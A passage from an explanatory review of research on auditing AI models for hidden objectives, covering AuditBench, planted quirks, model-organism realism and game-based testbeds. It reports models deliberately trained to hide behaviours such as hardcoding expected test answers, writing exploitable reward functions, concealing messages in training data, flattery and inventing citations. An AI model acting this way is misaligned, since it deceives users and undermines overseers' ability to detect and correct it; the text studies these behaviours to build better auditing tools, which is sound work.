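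The auditor is an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It can always chat with the model it is auditing, and in most runs it has one extra tool. At the end, it makes ten guesses about the hidden behaviour and succeeds if another model judges any of them correct. There is no penalty for wrong guesses, so the scores don't measure false alarms. Sheshadri and colleagues ran the agent 16 times for each combination of model and tool.

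| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Continuing plain text, with prompts written in bulk by a helper model | 58.0% |
| Having the model write the user's messages, with bulk prompts | 53.2% |
| Prefilling replies, with bulk prompts | 51.6% |
| No extra tool | 35.5% |
| The same three methods, with prompts written by the agent | 34.5–35.0% |
| Reports from Petri, a program that tests models in long conversations | 30.9% |
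| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools do not use the model's activations. Of the tools that do, the most useful were activation oracles (language models trained to describe activations in words) and a steering vector derived from prefill attacks. Each beat plain chat on eight of the 14 behaviours. Sparse autoencoders and the logit lens added little.

How a model was trained affected the agent's success as much as the tool did. Averaged over all tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on models trained with documents and the milder method, but in only 22.2% on those trained with conversations and KTO. For the first group, tools that use activations raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. These tools made almost no difference for models trained with conversations and the milder method, and lowered success by 3.5 to 3.8 points for models trained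 with KTO. On models trained with conversations and KTO, nine of the 12 tools did worse than plain chat, and none beat it by more than 2.1 points.

The best tool's success also came mainly from models trained on plain-text documents that described their behaviour, where it reached 86.6% with the milder method and 82.6% with KTO. The tool makes models continue plain text, so it may partly be recovering those descriptions.

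Planting an objective can also have side effects. After a first round of experiments, the researchers found that models trained with KTO often continued past their answer and wrote the user's next message, because a bug had affected 11.2% of the training pairs. They corrected the data, retrained the models and repeated the experiments, which produced the figures above.

### Why good evidence may not help the agent

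Sheshadri and colleagues found that a tool can produce relevant evidence without making the agent more successful. They call this the tool-to-agent gap. In one of their measures of evidence, a language model sees a tool's output and the true behaviour, then judges whether the output points to that behaviour. The agent's task is much harder because it has to think of the behaviour first.

One planted model cheats on unsolvable programming problems by writing code that returns the answers the tests expect. The sparse autoencoder found features about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which is a strong hint, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and coding and missed the cheating. Another model becomes peppier as a conversation goes on. Petri's reports described this directly, but the agent mistook it for sycophancy.

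Agents also fail to make good use of their tools. In two thirds of the runs that offered the plain-text tool without bulk prompts, the agent never called it. When agents used prefilling, they often wrote openings that the model would probably have produced anyway. The bulk versions work better largely because a helper model writes many varied prompts for the agent.

A tool can also distract the agent from a search that would have worked. Agents that read Petri's reports questioned the model about a third as often as agents with no extra tool, and half of these agents used their questions to pursue ideas from the reports, such as self-preservation. Steering models towards honesty made them confess to faults they didn't have.

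Some tools did help the agent in particular cases. For example, one model was trained to be sceptical of laws that regulate AI, using documents and the milder method. The agent found this behaviour in one of 16 runs with plain chat and in eight with the sparse autoencoder, whose features about AI governance led it to ask about policy. It found the behaviour in 14 runs with activation oracles and in 15 with bulk prefilling. A low score in *AuditBench* therefore doesn't prove that a tool's output lacks the answer, and Sheshadri and colleagues think that more capable agents may make better use of that output.

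### Which of the 14 behaviours are objectives?

A planted objective is an outcome that a model is meant to pursue by whatever means fit the situation, whereas a planted habit is a response to a certain kind of prompt. A tool can identify a habit without reading a goal. The descriptions in *AuditBench* suggest the following division, though several cases are debatable.

| Type | Hidden behaviours |
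|---|---|
| Pursues an outcome | Protecting animals by withholding information from users who might harm them; making users emotionally attached |
| Could serve an outcome or be a habit | Favouring Russia's interests; scepticism about AI regulation; self-promotion; hiding messages about AI welfare in training data; writing reward functions with loopholes |
| Habit | Flattery; growing pep; deferring to users who are wrong; defending the dignity of objects; inventing citations; faking solutions to programming problems; giving Anthropic researchers only positive feedback |

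Each of the 14 is more than a fact the model knows, although the models trained on documents also learned facts about their own supposed behaviour.

The two clearest objectives hardly test the tools, because the agent can find them through ordinary chat. With no extra tool, it identified the animal-welfare behaviour in 60 of 64 runs and reliably found the attempts at emotional attachment. The differences between tools therefore come mostly from the other 12 behaviours.

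Even these two may be habits rather than goals. Sheshadri and colleagues checked that the behaviours had taken hold by using new scenarios from the same automated process that produced the training conversations. This shows that a behaviour carries over to similar prompts, but the check has no equivalent of the five held-out biases. One way to tell a habit from a goal would be to have a user ask for help trapping an injured fox to take it to a vet. A model that refuses whenever someone mentions trapping animals would refuse here too, while a model with the goal of keeping animals safe should help. The scoring in *AuditBench* doesn't require the agent to tell these apart, because a guess only has to describe the model's behaviour, without explaining the reason for it.

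## Do planted objectives resemble those a model learns on its own?

In *AuditBench*, the way researchers planted a behaviour affected an auditor's success as much as the choice of tool did. This is a problem for tests that rely on planted objectives, because developers who audit a real model want to find goals it learned in ordinary training, as the maze agents learned to head for the corner. If planting leaves traces that ordinary training doesn't, a tool could score well on the test by detecting those traces, then fail on models that learned their goals in ordinary training.

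### The trace of narrow training

Researchers usually plant a behaviour by narrow fine-tuning, which means training a finished chatbot a little further on data about that one behaviour. Minder and colleagues found that this leaves a trace in the model's activations, even on text unrelated to the behaviour.

Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, use a version of their method. ("Model organism" is the field's term for a model deliberately trained to show a behaviour so that others can study it.) They run the planted model and the original on the same 10,000 passages of web text, and record the activations in a middle layer at each of the first five tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each of the five positions they compute the average difference

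δ = (1/n) × Σ (h′ᵢ − hᵢ)

where h′ᵢ is the planted model's activation on passage i, hᵢ is the original model's, and n is 10,000. Whatever both models compute about a passage cancels in the subtraction, and differences that depend on the particular passage mostly average out. What remains is a shift that training added to everything the model reads.

To turn δ into words, they use Patchscopes, which inserts a vector into a model's processing of another prompt and records which tokens the model then favours. A language model judges how many of the top 20 tokens at each position relate to the planted behaviour. Researchers can also apply the logit lens by computing Uδ, or steer the planted model with an enlarged δ and read what it writes. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) reports that Minder and colleagues found such steering was often enough to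 uncover the behaviour.

Mixing unrelated data into training weakened the trace, even at one unrelated example for every ten about the behaviour. A plausible reason is that a permanent shift towards cakes doesn't increase the training loss when every example is about cakes, but does when some examples are unrelated.

A tool that reads this trace may be detecting just the topic of the training data, because a model that has only learned facts about cakes could show the same shift as one that tries to get cakes made.

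### The same quirk, planted seven ways

Szablewski and colleagues tested how much the training method matters. They planted each of three harmless quirks in OLMo 2 1B, a small model whose training data are public, and in Google's Gemma 3 1B. The quirks were treating eight false claims about baking cakes as true (such as an oven temperature of 450°F), favouring Italian dishes when the subject is food, and mentioning submarines when the subject is military.

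Six of their seven methods train a finished model on example conversations, documents that convey the quirk, or pairs of better and worse answers (direct preference optimisation, or DPO), each with or without an equal amount of unrelated data. The seventh, integrated DPO, is meant to be more realistic. It repeats the DPO stage of OLMo's original training, with under 2.5% of the pairs altered or added to carry the quirk. For the submarine quirk, that was about 7,000 of 385,283 pairs. Planting the same quirk afterwards, using DPO without unrelated data, took 368 examples, all about submarines.

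A quirk that appears more often is easier to detect, so the researchers adjusted the training until all versions showed it about equally often on relevant prompts. Nearly all were within six percentage points of the integrated version. In OLMo, the integrated version showed the cake quirk in 30.6% of responses, the Italian one in 11.5% and the submarine one in 80.5%. *AuditBench* does not match rates in this way, so some of the differences between its training methods may come from how strongly the models learned each behaviour. Szablewski and colleagues also excluded the submarine models trained on documents, because an auditor could too often guess the quirk from their ordinary answers.

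They then tried four tools on activation differences: steering, the logit lens and two newer ones.

An activation oracle, which *AuditBench* also included, can answer questions about the activations it is given. Here the researchers gave it activation differences collected on 20 prompts unrelated to the quirk and asked only general questions about what the activations contained. A separate language model, which was not told the quirk, read 250 of the oracle's answers at a time and guessed what training had changed.

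The Jacobian lens corrects a weakness of the logit lens, which treats a middle layer as if it had the same format as the last one. It uses a matrix, J = E[∂h_final/∂h], that estimates how a small change in the middle layer's activations h would change the last layer's, averaged over many texts. The Jacobian lens then computes UJh, where the logit lens computes Uh.

The researchers score each lens by giving a language model a description of the quirk, having it mark which of the top 100 tokens are relevant, and adding up the probabilities of those marked. The table gives this total for the logit lens on the OLMo models, using whichever of three layers scored highest.

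| Training method | Cakes | Italian food | Submarines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated DPO | 0.20% | 2.4% | 3.4% |
| Later DPO, mixed | 0.03% | 1.9% | 9.5% |
| Later DPO, unmixed | 0.07% | 0.88% | 20.8% |
| Conversations, mixed | 0.01% | 0.10% | 16.2% |
| Conversations, unmixed | 0.04% | 0.09% | 68.7% |
| Documents, mixed | 2.1% | 0.12% | Set aside |
| Documents, unmixed | 2.4% | 0.04% | Set aside |

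For submarines, the most readable version scores 20 times as high as the least readable, although the two mention submarines about equally often. The order of the versions also changes from quirk to quirk. The version made with documents is the easiest to read for the cake quirk but among the hardest for the Italian one. Many of the small values are probably noise, which the researchers estimated by having the judge for one quirk score models that had a different quirk.

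The integrated models were generally the hardest or second hardest to read with activation oracles and steering, for every quirk and both base models. Oracles led to the right quirk in 10.8% of cases for integrated models, compared with 41.1% on average for all the trained models. The table's highest score for Italian food, 2.4% for the integrated version, is weak evidence of an exception because it comes from the middle layer, where Szablewski and colleagues report no Italian score above the noise. In the last two layers, the integrated version scores far below the mixed DPO version.

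The researchers also made 96 distilled models by having a planted model answer prompts and training a fresh model of the other type on its answers. With quirk frequency again matched, oracle accuracy on models distilled from trained ones averaged 16.3%, and 5.6% when the teacher had learned its quirk through DPO. The researchers suggest that planted models are easy to read partly because their training texts have an unnatural style. A distilled model is trained only on its teacher's ordinary answers, so it doesn't pick up that style.

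Mixing in unrelated data was a less reliable disguise than Minder and colleagues had found. In eight comparisons using oracles, it lowered accuracy substantially in two, raised it in two and made little difference in four. But for submarines, where the logit lens gives a strong signal, it lowered the scores by more than half.

All these scores depend on having the original model for comparison. When the researchers applied the logit lens to the planted models alone, no submarine version scored above 0.1% in any of the three layers. Auditors of a real model may have an earlier version to compare it with, but the difference between the two would include all of the thousands of things that ordinary training changes.

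The models are very small, and none of the three quirks is an outcome to pursue, so the experiment tests how readable habits and beliefs are, rather than goals. Chance in training probably doesn't explain the spread in scores, though, because reordering the training data changed the scores little for the cake quirk, the only one the researchers checked.

### Planting can also damage a model

Wang and colleagues have a different concern about realism. Further training can make a model worse at everything else, and a tool's score on a damaged model may not carry over to an undamaged one. They propose judging planted models by three criteria.

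| Criterion | How they measure it |
|---|---|
| The behaviour has taken hold | How often it appears when its trigger is present, and how often when the trigger is removed |
| General abilities have survived | Scores on MMLU (a test of knowledge), on MT-Bench (the quality of chat answers) and, for specialised models, on questions from their field |
| Outputs are natural | Whether a judge can tell the model's written reasoning from the original's, and how many of the tokens decoded from δ relate to the behaviour |

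The ability and naturalness measures are rescaled so that 1 means "indistinguishable from the original model". For example, if the judge identifies the source of the reasoning with accuracy d, the score is 2(1 − d), capped at 1. The model scores 1 if the judge does no better than guessing and 0 if the judge is always right.

Wang and colleagues first applied these measures to 80 models from Pando, a set that Zhong and colleagues released in 2026. Each Pando model says whether to buy a car according to a hidden decision tree with up to four levels. The simplest trees have a single test, such as "yes if the car dates from 2010 or earlier". Zhong and colleagues had trained the models to answer with only "yes" or "no". In the 80 models, chat quality had dropped to 85.7% of the original model's and the naturalness of the reasoning to 46.7%. Wang and colleagues then used DPO to plant the same 80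 rules again, to at least 95% accuracy, with much less damage.

This produced 80 pairs of models with the same rule and different amounts of damage. They tried nine methods on each model, including two baselines. In most of the methods, a language model is given ten of the planted model's decisions and a tool's output and writes down the rule, and a second language model applies that rule to 90 new cars. With the logit lens, rule-finding improved most for the models whose knowledge and chat quality had recovered most. Changes in the four rescaled scores explained 25% of the variation in the lens's improvement, beyond what tree depth explained. Of the other methods, only circuit tracing, which maps how features influence one another, showed a relationship that remained significant after correction for multiple tests, and that relationship depended on a few individual models.

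The results also vary between runs. When the researchers ran one tool five times on the same model with a three-level tree, the accuracy of the resulting rules ranged from 47% to 87%, so they discarded the best and worst of five runs and averaged the other three.

A similar pattern appeared in 19 of the OLMo models from the lottery study, where the logit lens tended to work better on models that were closer to their originals. Its success correlated at 0.76 with a model's MMLU score, 0.61 with its chat quality and 0.58 with the naturalness of its reasoning.

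### Three medical biases

Wang and colleagues also planted biases in versions of Llama 3.1 8B that answer multiple-choice medical questions. One set of models favours a diagnosis of rheumatoid arthritis for women, another aggressive treatment for young patients, and a third low doses for Asian patients. The researchers trained only the choice of answer and let the written reasoning develop by itself. They kept 163 models that showed the bias often enough with its trigger and rarely enough without it.

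Hardly any of the tokens decoded from δ in these models related to the bias, so narrow fine-tuning doesn't always leave a trace that this method can detect. Mixing in chat data therefore had no such trace to remove, and it made the reasoning less natural in all six comparisons because the models picked up the chat data's formatting and style.

An AI auditor then tried to identify each bias, with or without a tool. Its success depended heavily on what the model wrote. The models' reasoning openly used the patient's race in 79% of the biased answers, gender in 44% and age in 9%. The auditor found the race bias most easily and the age bias least easily. All three tools helped with race, but steering towards honesty made the auditor worse at finding the age bias. In one case the steered model invented a lithium prescription, and the auditor looked for a bias about bipolar disorder without testing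 the effect of the patient's age.

The link between a model's health and its readability was much less consistent here. The table shows how three ability measures correlate with the share of Jacobian-lens tokens related to the bias.

| Bias | MMLU | Chat quality | Medical accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.49 |
| Gender | 0.11 | −0.40 | 0.01 |
| Age | −0.27 | −0.49 | −0.33 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that their scores predict how much a tool will reveal about a planted bias. But a healthier model is easier to read if the bias concerns race and harder if it concerns age, so the scores are little help to an auditor who doesn't yet know the bias. Only one of the 60 correlations with the auditor's final score remained significant after correction for multiple tests.

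The 163 models aren't independent either. The researchers made 58 of them by blending another planted model's weights, W, with the original model's, W₀, as (1 − q)W₀ + qW. Blending did help in one age-bias model, where lowering q from 1 to 0.8 left the rate of biased answers about the same while medical accuracy and the naturalness of the reasoning began to recover.

### How can both findings hold?

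The two studies appear to conflict. In the lottery, the most realistic training made quirks hard to read, but Wang's group found that the logit lens worked better on models closer to their originals.

One explanation is that the two groups mean different things by realism. Szablewski and colleagues varied how concentrated the quirk was in the training data, while Wang and colleagues measured what else the training did to the model. Narrow training could affect how readable a quirk is in two opposite ways. It adds a permanent shift that makes the quirk easier to read, but it may also damage the processing that a lens relies on, since a lens can produce meaningful words only if the activations still lead to them. An integrated quirk would then be hard to read because it has little of the shift, and a badly planted one would be hard to read because the model is damaged. A concentrated quirk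 in an undamaged model would be the easiest to read.

The tools and prompts also differ. The lottery's result for integrated training comes from activation oracles and steering, applied to prompts unrelated to the quirk, so a tool can find the quirk only if traces of it appear on those prompts too. Pando applies the logit lens while the model is using its rule to decide about a car. A healthy model might represent its rule clearly while using it and show little of it elsewhere. But this can't explain the result for the 19 lottery models, which came from rerunning the lottery's own logit-lens test.

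The correlation may simply reflect which training methods and quirks were in the sample. Wang and colleagues report that, in the lottery models, DPO preserved abilities better than the other methods. In the logit-lens table, the DPO versions are the easiest to read for Italian food but mostly the hardest for submarines, and a model's closeness to its original can't explain both results.

To separate these explanations, researchers would have to vary damage and concentration independently. They could train an integrated model on repetitive text until its chat quality falls, while checking that the quirk appears as often as before. If damage hinders the logit lens, the lens's score should fall too. They could also raise the share of quirk data in integrated training from 2% to 20% and then 80%, while holding the model's abilities and the frequency of the quirk constant. If concentration creates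 the trace, oracles and steering should improve at each step. Researchers would need to run every tool on every model, with related and unrelated prompts.

### Scoring tools on behaviour that nobody planted

Even in integrated training, researchers plant the quirk. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) instead look for odd behaviour a model already has. They sample 30 responses to each of tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations with users. A language model flags unexpected behaviour, and an AI investigator then edits the prompt in 5 to 15 ways and measures how often the behaviour still occurs.

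In one case, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a function, `randomNum(max, min)`, in 26 of 30 responses when asked to explain some code. It made the error in only 1 of 30 after the investigator renamed the parameters `a` and `b`. In another case, a model turned a light comedy into a story of psychological decline. The phrase "I'm hooked on being accepted" seemed to be the cause, because the story stayed a comedy when the investigator changed "I'm hooked on" to "I love".

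These experiments supply the ground truth. Each test item is a claim that a certain edit would change how often the behaviour occurs. The claim counts as true if the edit changed the rate by at least 50 percentage points, and false if the change was 15 points or less. The false claims are hard to dismiss because the investigator thought they were worth testing too.

Karvonen and colleagues gave such claims to a predictor, a language model that reads the conversation and estimates whether the claim is true. Some predictors could also consult a tool up to five times. The tools were activation oracles, sparse autoencoders and natural-language autoencoders, which are models trained to describe an activation in free text. None of the tools improved the predictions for either of the two target models. The result held across three families of predictor and after an overnight automated search for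 better prompts and settings. Karvonen also led the work that introduced activation oracles, so unfamiliarity with that tool is unlikely to explain the failure.

The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the thing being edited and the behaviour, but almost never connected the two. Among claims where the edit changed the behaviour, the natural-language autoencoder's descriptions stated a causal link for only 0.6%.

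This method is considerably more realistic because the behaviours come from ordinary training and varied conversations. There is no narrow fine-tuning to leave a trace and no matching "before" model to subtract. Each investigation costs only about $1–2.

This approach leaves the causes uncertain. Renaming the parameters shows that their names matter in that prompt, but not what the model computes from them or which training data are responsible. The investigator's written explanation may be partly wrong or miss an important influence, so Karvonen and colleagues don't treat it as ground truth. They can label only the edits that someone thought to try. They also use language models to filter out cases with confounded edits or unstable behaviour. The remaining behaviours have fairly clear causes, though the results were similar without the filters.

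The negative result is also narrower than it looks. The predictor sees the whole conversation, and the model wasn't trained to hide anything, so the text alone may contain most of what a tool could add. The study excluded steering and activation patching because a predictor that could intervene might approximate the experiment instead of predicting its result. Many of the behaviours are mistakes or verbal associations. Misreading a function, for example, doesn't serve any outcome, so a tool's success or failure on such cases doesn't show whether it can read goals.

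### What planting still offers

Researchers who plant a behaviour know what they changed. They can train the same model without the relevant data and see whether the behaviour disappears, as Marks and colleagues did when they left out the invented documents. They may not know exactly what the model learned, but they know much more about where it came from than anyone knows about where Gemma's trouble with parameter names came from.

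Researchers who plant an objective can also repeat the planting with one detail changed, which nobody can do with a naturally learned goal. The best evidence that planted models can mislead therefore comes from experiments on planted models. Szablewski and colleagues had to plant the same quirk seven ways to show that the training method matters, and Wang and colleagues needed two versions of each Pando rule to compare changes in damage with changes in readability.

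Knowing the answer also lets researchers remove clues that would give it away. Because they knew the medical model's bias, Wang and colleagues could choose the auditor's ten sample answers so that the model was right about equally often with and without the trigger. Otherwise the auditor could have found the bias by checking what the wrong answers had in common. In the tests on natural behaviour, the predictor is given a proposed cause and judges whether it is right. It does not have to generate the cause, which is the step where many *AuditBench* agents failed.

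The two approaches could check each other. Researchers could run the prompt-editing investigator on integrated or distilled models, without telling it what they planted, and count how often it identifies the right trigger. That would give a rough error rate for its explanations when nobody knows the answer.

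## Which properties of a testbed matter most?

A tool can score well for the wrong reason in all four settings. It can rely on general knowledge of chess, the record of an agent's training, or traces left by narrow fine-tuning. Seven properties of a testbed guard against such mistakes. No existing testbed has all seven, so researchers have to decide which they can do without.

### Truth about the world and truth about the goal

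The most basic property is a ground truth that researchers know independently of the tool. Without it, they can judge the tool's output only by whether it sounds plausible, so they miss plausible errors. Board games supply plenty of ground truth because the rules determine where every piece stands after each move. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024) uses it to test sparse autoencoders on two language models trained only on lists of moves, one from 20 million games of Othello and the other from 16 million human games of chess. Researchers can then check the autoencoders' features against the actual board.

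The ground truth must also cover what the tool is meant to read. Both models learned to predict the next move, not to win, and the Othello games consisted of random legal moves, so even the players weren't trying to win. Knowing the exact board lets researchers catch false claims about what these models represent, but not about what they pursue.

A testbed for goals also needs enough cases that distinguish the true goal from similar ones. Otherwise, a tool can report a goal that merely coincides with the true one, and nobody will notice. In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020), researchers used an expert player's moves to train networks to predict the reward in simple grid worlds. On levels like those in training, the predictions could closely match the true reward even when the network had learned a different rule. When the researchers removed the goal square from a level, one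 network predicted a reward of 1, as if the agent had just reached the goal.

Suppose a mouse wants cheese, and a researcher tests three tools on it in 1,000 mazes. In 950 of them, the cheese is in the corner, so a tool is scored as correct whether it answers "cheese" or "corner".

| Invented tool | Score on all 1,000 mazes | Score on the 50 mazes where the goals differ |
|---|---|---|
| Always answers "corner" | 95% | 0% |
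| Reads the goal correctly 90% of the time | 90% | 90% |
| Always answers "cheese" | 100% | 100% |

On the full set, the tool that ignores the network and answers "corner" beats the one that reads the goal fairly well. Only 50 mazes test the "corner" tool, so the researcher should report the score on those separately. With so few mazes, the 90% tool's score has a margin of about eight points either way. More mazes would narrow that margin, but exposing the tool that always answers "cheese" requires a second network with a different goal.

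Researchers can also make a testbed more discriminating by removing uninformative cases. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Erik Jenner's team wanted to know whether Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine modelled on AlphaZero, considers future moves before choosing one, but the network could solve many of their chess puzzles by recognising a familiar pattern. They therefore discarded every puzzle that a much weaker network could also solve, which made their results cleaner.

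### Predicting the effect of a change

Interventions guard against reading information that a network contains but does not use. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) calls them an important validity check on probes. But the tool's account has to predict an intervention's effect in advance, because almost any large enough change to a network will alter its behaviour somehow.

*The Weight of Silence* (Kshirsagar, 2026) shows how much results depend on the choice of intervention. Kshirsagar trained Qwen3-14B, an openly available language model, to reason silently before giving a chess move. The model fed its last-layer activations back in as input four times in a row instead of writing out part of its reasoning. Researchers often assume that such a model uses these vectors as a scratchpad. Kshirsagar replaced or removed the vectors and counted how many of the model's moves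 were legal in the same 100 positions, before and after reinforcement learning.

| What the model received in place of its four vectors | Legal moves before reinforcement learning | Legal moves after |
|---|---|---|
| Its own vectors, unchanged | 48% | 58% |
| One fixed vector, averaged over other boards | 48% | 58% |
| Random noise of the same size | 48% | 60% |
| Nothing | 44% | 57% |
| Padding of the same length | 39% | 53% |
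| Zeros | 1% | 9% |

The fixed vector and the noise did no harm, though neither contains information about the board. Zeros therefore more likely did harm because they are unlike any input the model met in training. A researcher who had tried only zeros would have concluded that the model depends heavily on its silent reasoning. A tool that read a plan from the four vectors would have found something the model doesn't need to make legal moves.

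The result is limited evidence about planning. The model chose Stockfish's preferred move in only 9–10% of positions, about as often as random choice among legal moves would, so the vectors may never have held a useful plan. The figures would also not change if the noise led the model to a different legal move. Kshirsagar repeated the tests after reinforcement learning on 1,000 positions. Removing the vectors then had a small but statistically significant effect, while the fixed vector and the noise still had none.

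### Counting false alarms

Researchers also need control networks that lack the goal the tool is meant to detect. If every network in the test has a hidden objective, a tool that reports one every time will look perfect. *AuditBench* has this weakness because it doesn't penalise wrong guesses.

Another invented example shows why false alarms matter in practice. A tool detects 80% of planted objectives and raises a false alarm on 20% of clean models. Developers use it on 1,000 models, 100 of which have a hidden objective. It raises 80 correct alarms on those 100 models and 180 false ones on the other 900, so only 80 of its 260 alarms, about 31%, are correct. In a test where half the models had a planted objective, 80% of its alarms would be correct.

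For 90% of the alarms to be right, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 1%. Ruling out a higher rate at the usual 95% confidence level would take about 300 clean models with no alarms. If the tool were tested on only 100 clean models and raised no alarms, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 3%.

Clean models should have had the same kind of training as the planted ones. If only the planted models have had extra training, a tool can separate the two groups by detecting that training. A better control is a model fine-tuned just as much on something harmless.

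Blind scoring prevents a different error, in which people read the answer they already know into an ambiguous output. Someone who knows that a model cheats on programming problems will see a feature for the input format of those problems as a strong clue, while anyone else would conclude only that the model has seen some code. Researchers can avoid part of this problem by having a program do the scoring, for example by comparing a plan in Sokoban with the agent's later moves. But they may still have chosen which channels to examine after seeing the results.

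If auditors know that every model has exactly one hidden behaviour, the test is only partly blind, because they will keep looking until something fits. Mixing in an undisclosed number of models with no hidden behaviour makes the test blind and also lets researchers measure the false-alarm rate.

### Where the goal came from, and in what kind of network

The last two properties affect how well a result generalizes. A testbed's networks should acquire their goals as real systems do. Otherwise, a tool may detect signs of the planting instead of the goal, and its users won't find out until it fails on a model with no planted goal. Szablewski and colleagues showed that the training method strongly affects how easily tools can read the same quirk. Maze and Sokoban agents are more realistic in this respect because they learned from reward, but training on a single reward in a single game is much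 simpler than the several stages of training behind a chatbot.

The networks should also resemble the systems of interest in type, size and range of abilities. Otherwise a tool can work on the networks for reasons that don't hold in those systems. Mini and colleagues, for example, could find the cheese channels by eye because those channels are laid out like the maze. A language model has no such layout, so success in mazes doesn't show that the same approach would find anything in a language model.

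The table compares the four settings on all seven properties.

| Property | Chess and similar games | Mazes | Sokoban | Planted objectives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent truth | Strong for positions and moves, weak for goals | Strong for locations and choices | Strong for plans, because the agent's later moves confirm them | Partial: the training data are known, but not exactly what the model learned |
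| Discriminating cases | Few, because most good moves serve winning | Many, because researchers can move the cheese | None yet for goals, but easy to build | Some, such as the five held-out biases |
| Interventions with predicted effects | Some, such as the activation patching that Jenner's team did in Leela | Good: a false cheese location attracts the mouse | Best: edits to path channels redirect boxes | Partial: researchers can retrain without the key data |
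| Goal acquired as real goals are | Partly: training rewards only the result | Partly: one reward in one game | Partly: one reward in one game | Usually not, because narrow fine-tuning is common |
| Controls with nothing to find | Some, such as handicapped agents | Some, such as a mouse that ignores cheese | Few: random channels serve as a comparison | Easy to make, but often missing |
| Blind scoring | Partly: programs label the positions | Rare | Partly: later moves decide the score | Strong in blind audits |
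| Similarity to systems of interest | Low | Low | Low | High |

Researchers can separate goals easily in mazes, but the networks are small and specialised. Tests with planted objectives use the kind of network the tools are meant to read, but it is hard to be sure what the model learned.

### A language model on a grid

One way to combine these strengths is to have a language model play a simple game, as Arghal and colleagues did with GPT-OSS-20B. The model moved through a grid, seeing all of it and choosing one step at a time, and they studied it with both behavioural tests and probes. The grids ranged from 7×7 to 15×15 squares and from open floors to mazes. The researchers used ten grids for each combination of size and wall density and ran the model ten times on each grid. A standard search algorithm finds the shortest routes, so they knew whether each move was one of the best available.

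The share of best moves fell from 97.3% on the smallest grids to 78.7% on the largest, and from 100% on open floors to 66.6% in mazes. Reflecting, rotating or transposing the grids, or swapping the start with the goal, didn't make them harder, and none of these changes made a significant difference. A mouse that always headed for the top right would have failed this test, so the model wasn't following a fixed direction of that kind.

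Arghal and colleagues also tested whether another object could distract the model from its goal. When a locked door blocked the way, the model always fetched the key and reached the goal. When they removed the door, making the key useless, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs. On grids with two equally short routes, it collected a useless key in 67.3% of runs. They suggest that the model associates keys with progress in games, and that this association competes with the instruction in the prompt.

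That could be a competing goal, but the evidence is modest. The model succeeded in 71.4% of the two-route runs with a key and 75.5% of the matching runs without one. With about 100 pairs of runs, a gap of that size could easily be due to chance. The two routes are also equally short, so collecting the key adds no steps. Even if the model often took the route with the key, that wouldn't show that it would give up anything for the key.

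The probes are better evidence of the model's beliefs than of its goals. On average, they placed the goal less than two squares from its real position, even on the largest grids. However, the prompt marks the goal with a letter, so a model could register its location without pursuing it. The probes had labels for the agent, the goal, walls, open squares and padding, but not for keys. They therefore weren't built to test whether the model treats a key as a second goal when it takes a detour to get one.

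The reconstructed map is also an imperfect guide to what the model acts on. Many of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the map. But of the moves that were wrong on the map, between 61% and 87% were right on the real grid, depending on grid size. A map with random errors of the same size would be a useful control. If the model's wrong moves were right on that map about as often as on the reconstructed one, the match would be weak evidence about the model's beliefs.

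Plans were harder to read than in Sokoban. The best decoder predicted all of the first five moves correctly in only 7.3% of cases, using activations recorded before the model reasoned in text. That is far better than the 0.1% expected from random guessing, but would be of little use for checking a tool that claims to read long-range plans.

The patching experiments gave clear results but did not separate a belief from a goal. On pairs of grids with different best moves, patching one layer at a time changed none of the model's 456 moves, while patching every layer at once always changed the move. In a control where the move should have stayed the same, it did so in all 144 cases. But patching every layer is close to giving the model the other grid, if done where it reads the grid, or the other answer, if done just before it answers.

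Games with exact ground truth work well for measuring a language model's skill and fairly well for measuring its beliefs. They don't by themselves test its goals, because the prompt specifies the goal and only the key competes with it. The game also has to suit the model's ability. When the researchers hid parts of the grid, GPT-OSS-20B kept retracing its steps and walking into walls. GPT-5.1-Thinking, a more capable model, also retraced its steps and headed for known dead ends. The researchers left that version out because they couldn't tell whether these failures came from a lack of skill or a lack of purpose.

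### Why a chess result may not transfer

Jenner considers his team's chess research interesting science but "only mildly useful for AI safety". The team found good evidence of look-ahead in the chess network Leela. Using activation patching, they found that the square where the network's move after next will land often stores very important information. A probe predicted that move with 92% accuracy in puzzles with a single clearly best continuation.

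One of his reasons is that looking ahead isn't the same as searching. The experiments show that Leela represents future moves along one good line of play, but they don't show that it compares several lines. A commenter doubted that Leela looks ahead at all, and suggested that it may have memorised patterns that span several moves.

His other reason bears directly on goal-reading tools. Safety researchers worry about learned search partly because a network might contain a general search process and a separate, compact representation of its objective. Someone could then read the objective, or even overwrite it to redirect the search. Jenner never expected to find this in Leela and thinks it quite unlikely to be there. Any search Leela does would probably consist of chess-specific rules of thumb, and it could work without any representation of winning as an objective.

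If he is right, a tool that finds no goal in a chess network may be working properly. A network that has only ever pursued one objective doesn't need to store it separately, because all of its computation can be geared to winning. Most of the networks in the maze and Sokoban studies also had a single reward throughout training. But chatbots get a new task with every prompt, so they need some way to keep track of the current one. A tool's failure on a single-goal network may therefore be weak evidence of how it would do on a chatbot.

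### Three ways to rank the properties

Researchers disagree about which properties should come first, largely because they expect tools to fail in different ways.

Some would put full access to the mechanism first. They assume that tools fail by misdescribing the network's computation, so the best test is a network whose computation is already understood. An extreme case is SYMPOL, a method in *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) that trains agents as decision trees, which people can read as a series of simple tests. In a small grid world with lava, a SYMPOL agent consistently solved the training level. Its tree showed that all it did was avoid stepping into the lava and keep an empty space on its left, which made it follow the wall. The researchers could see from this that it hadn't learned to seek the goal, and they built levels with the goal and lava in other places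 to test for this. A later version solved these levels and was still readable.

That demonstration is impressive, but a policy simple enough to read directly hardly needs a goal-reading tool. In larger networks, understanding how the network works doesn't always reveal its goal. For example, Taufeeque and colleagues traced how a Sokoban network forms its plans, but did not identify its goal.

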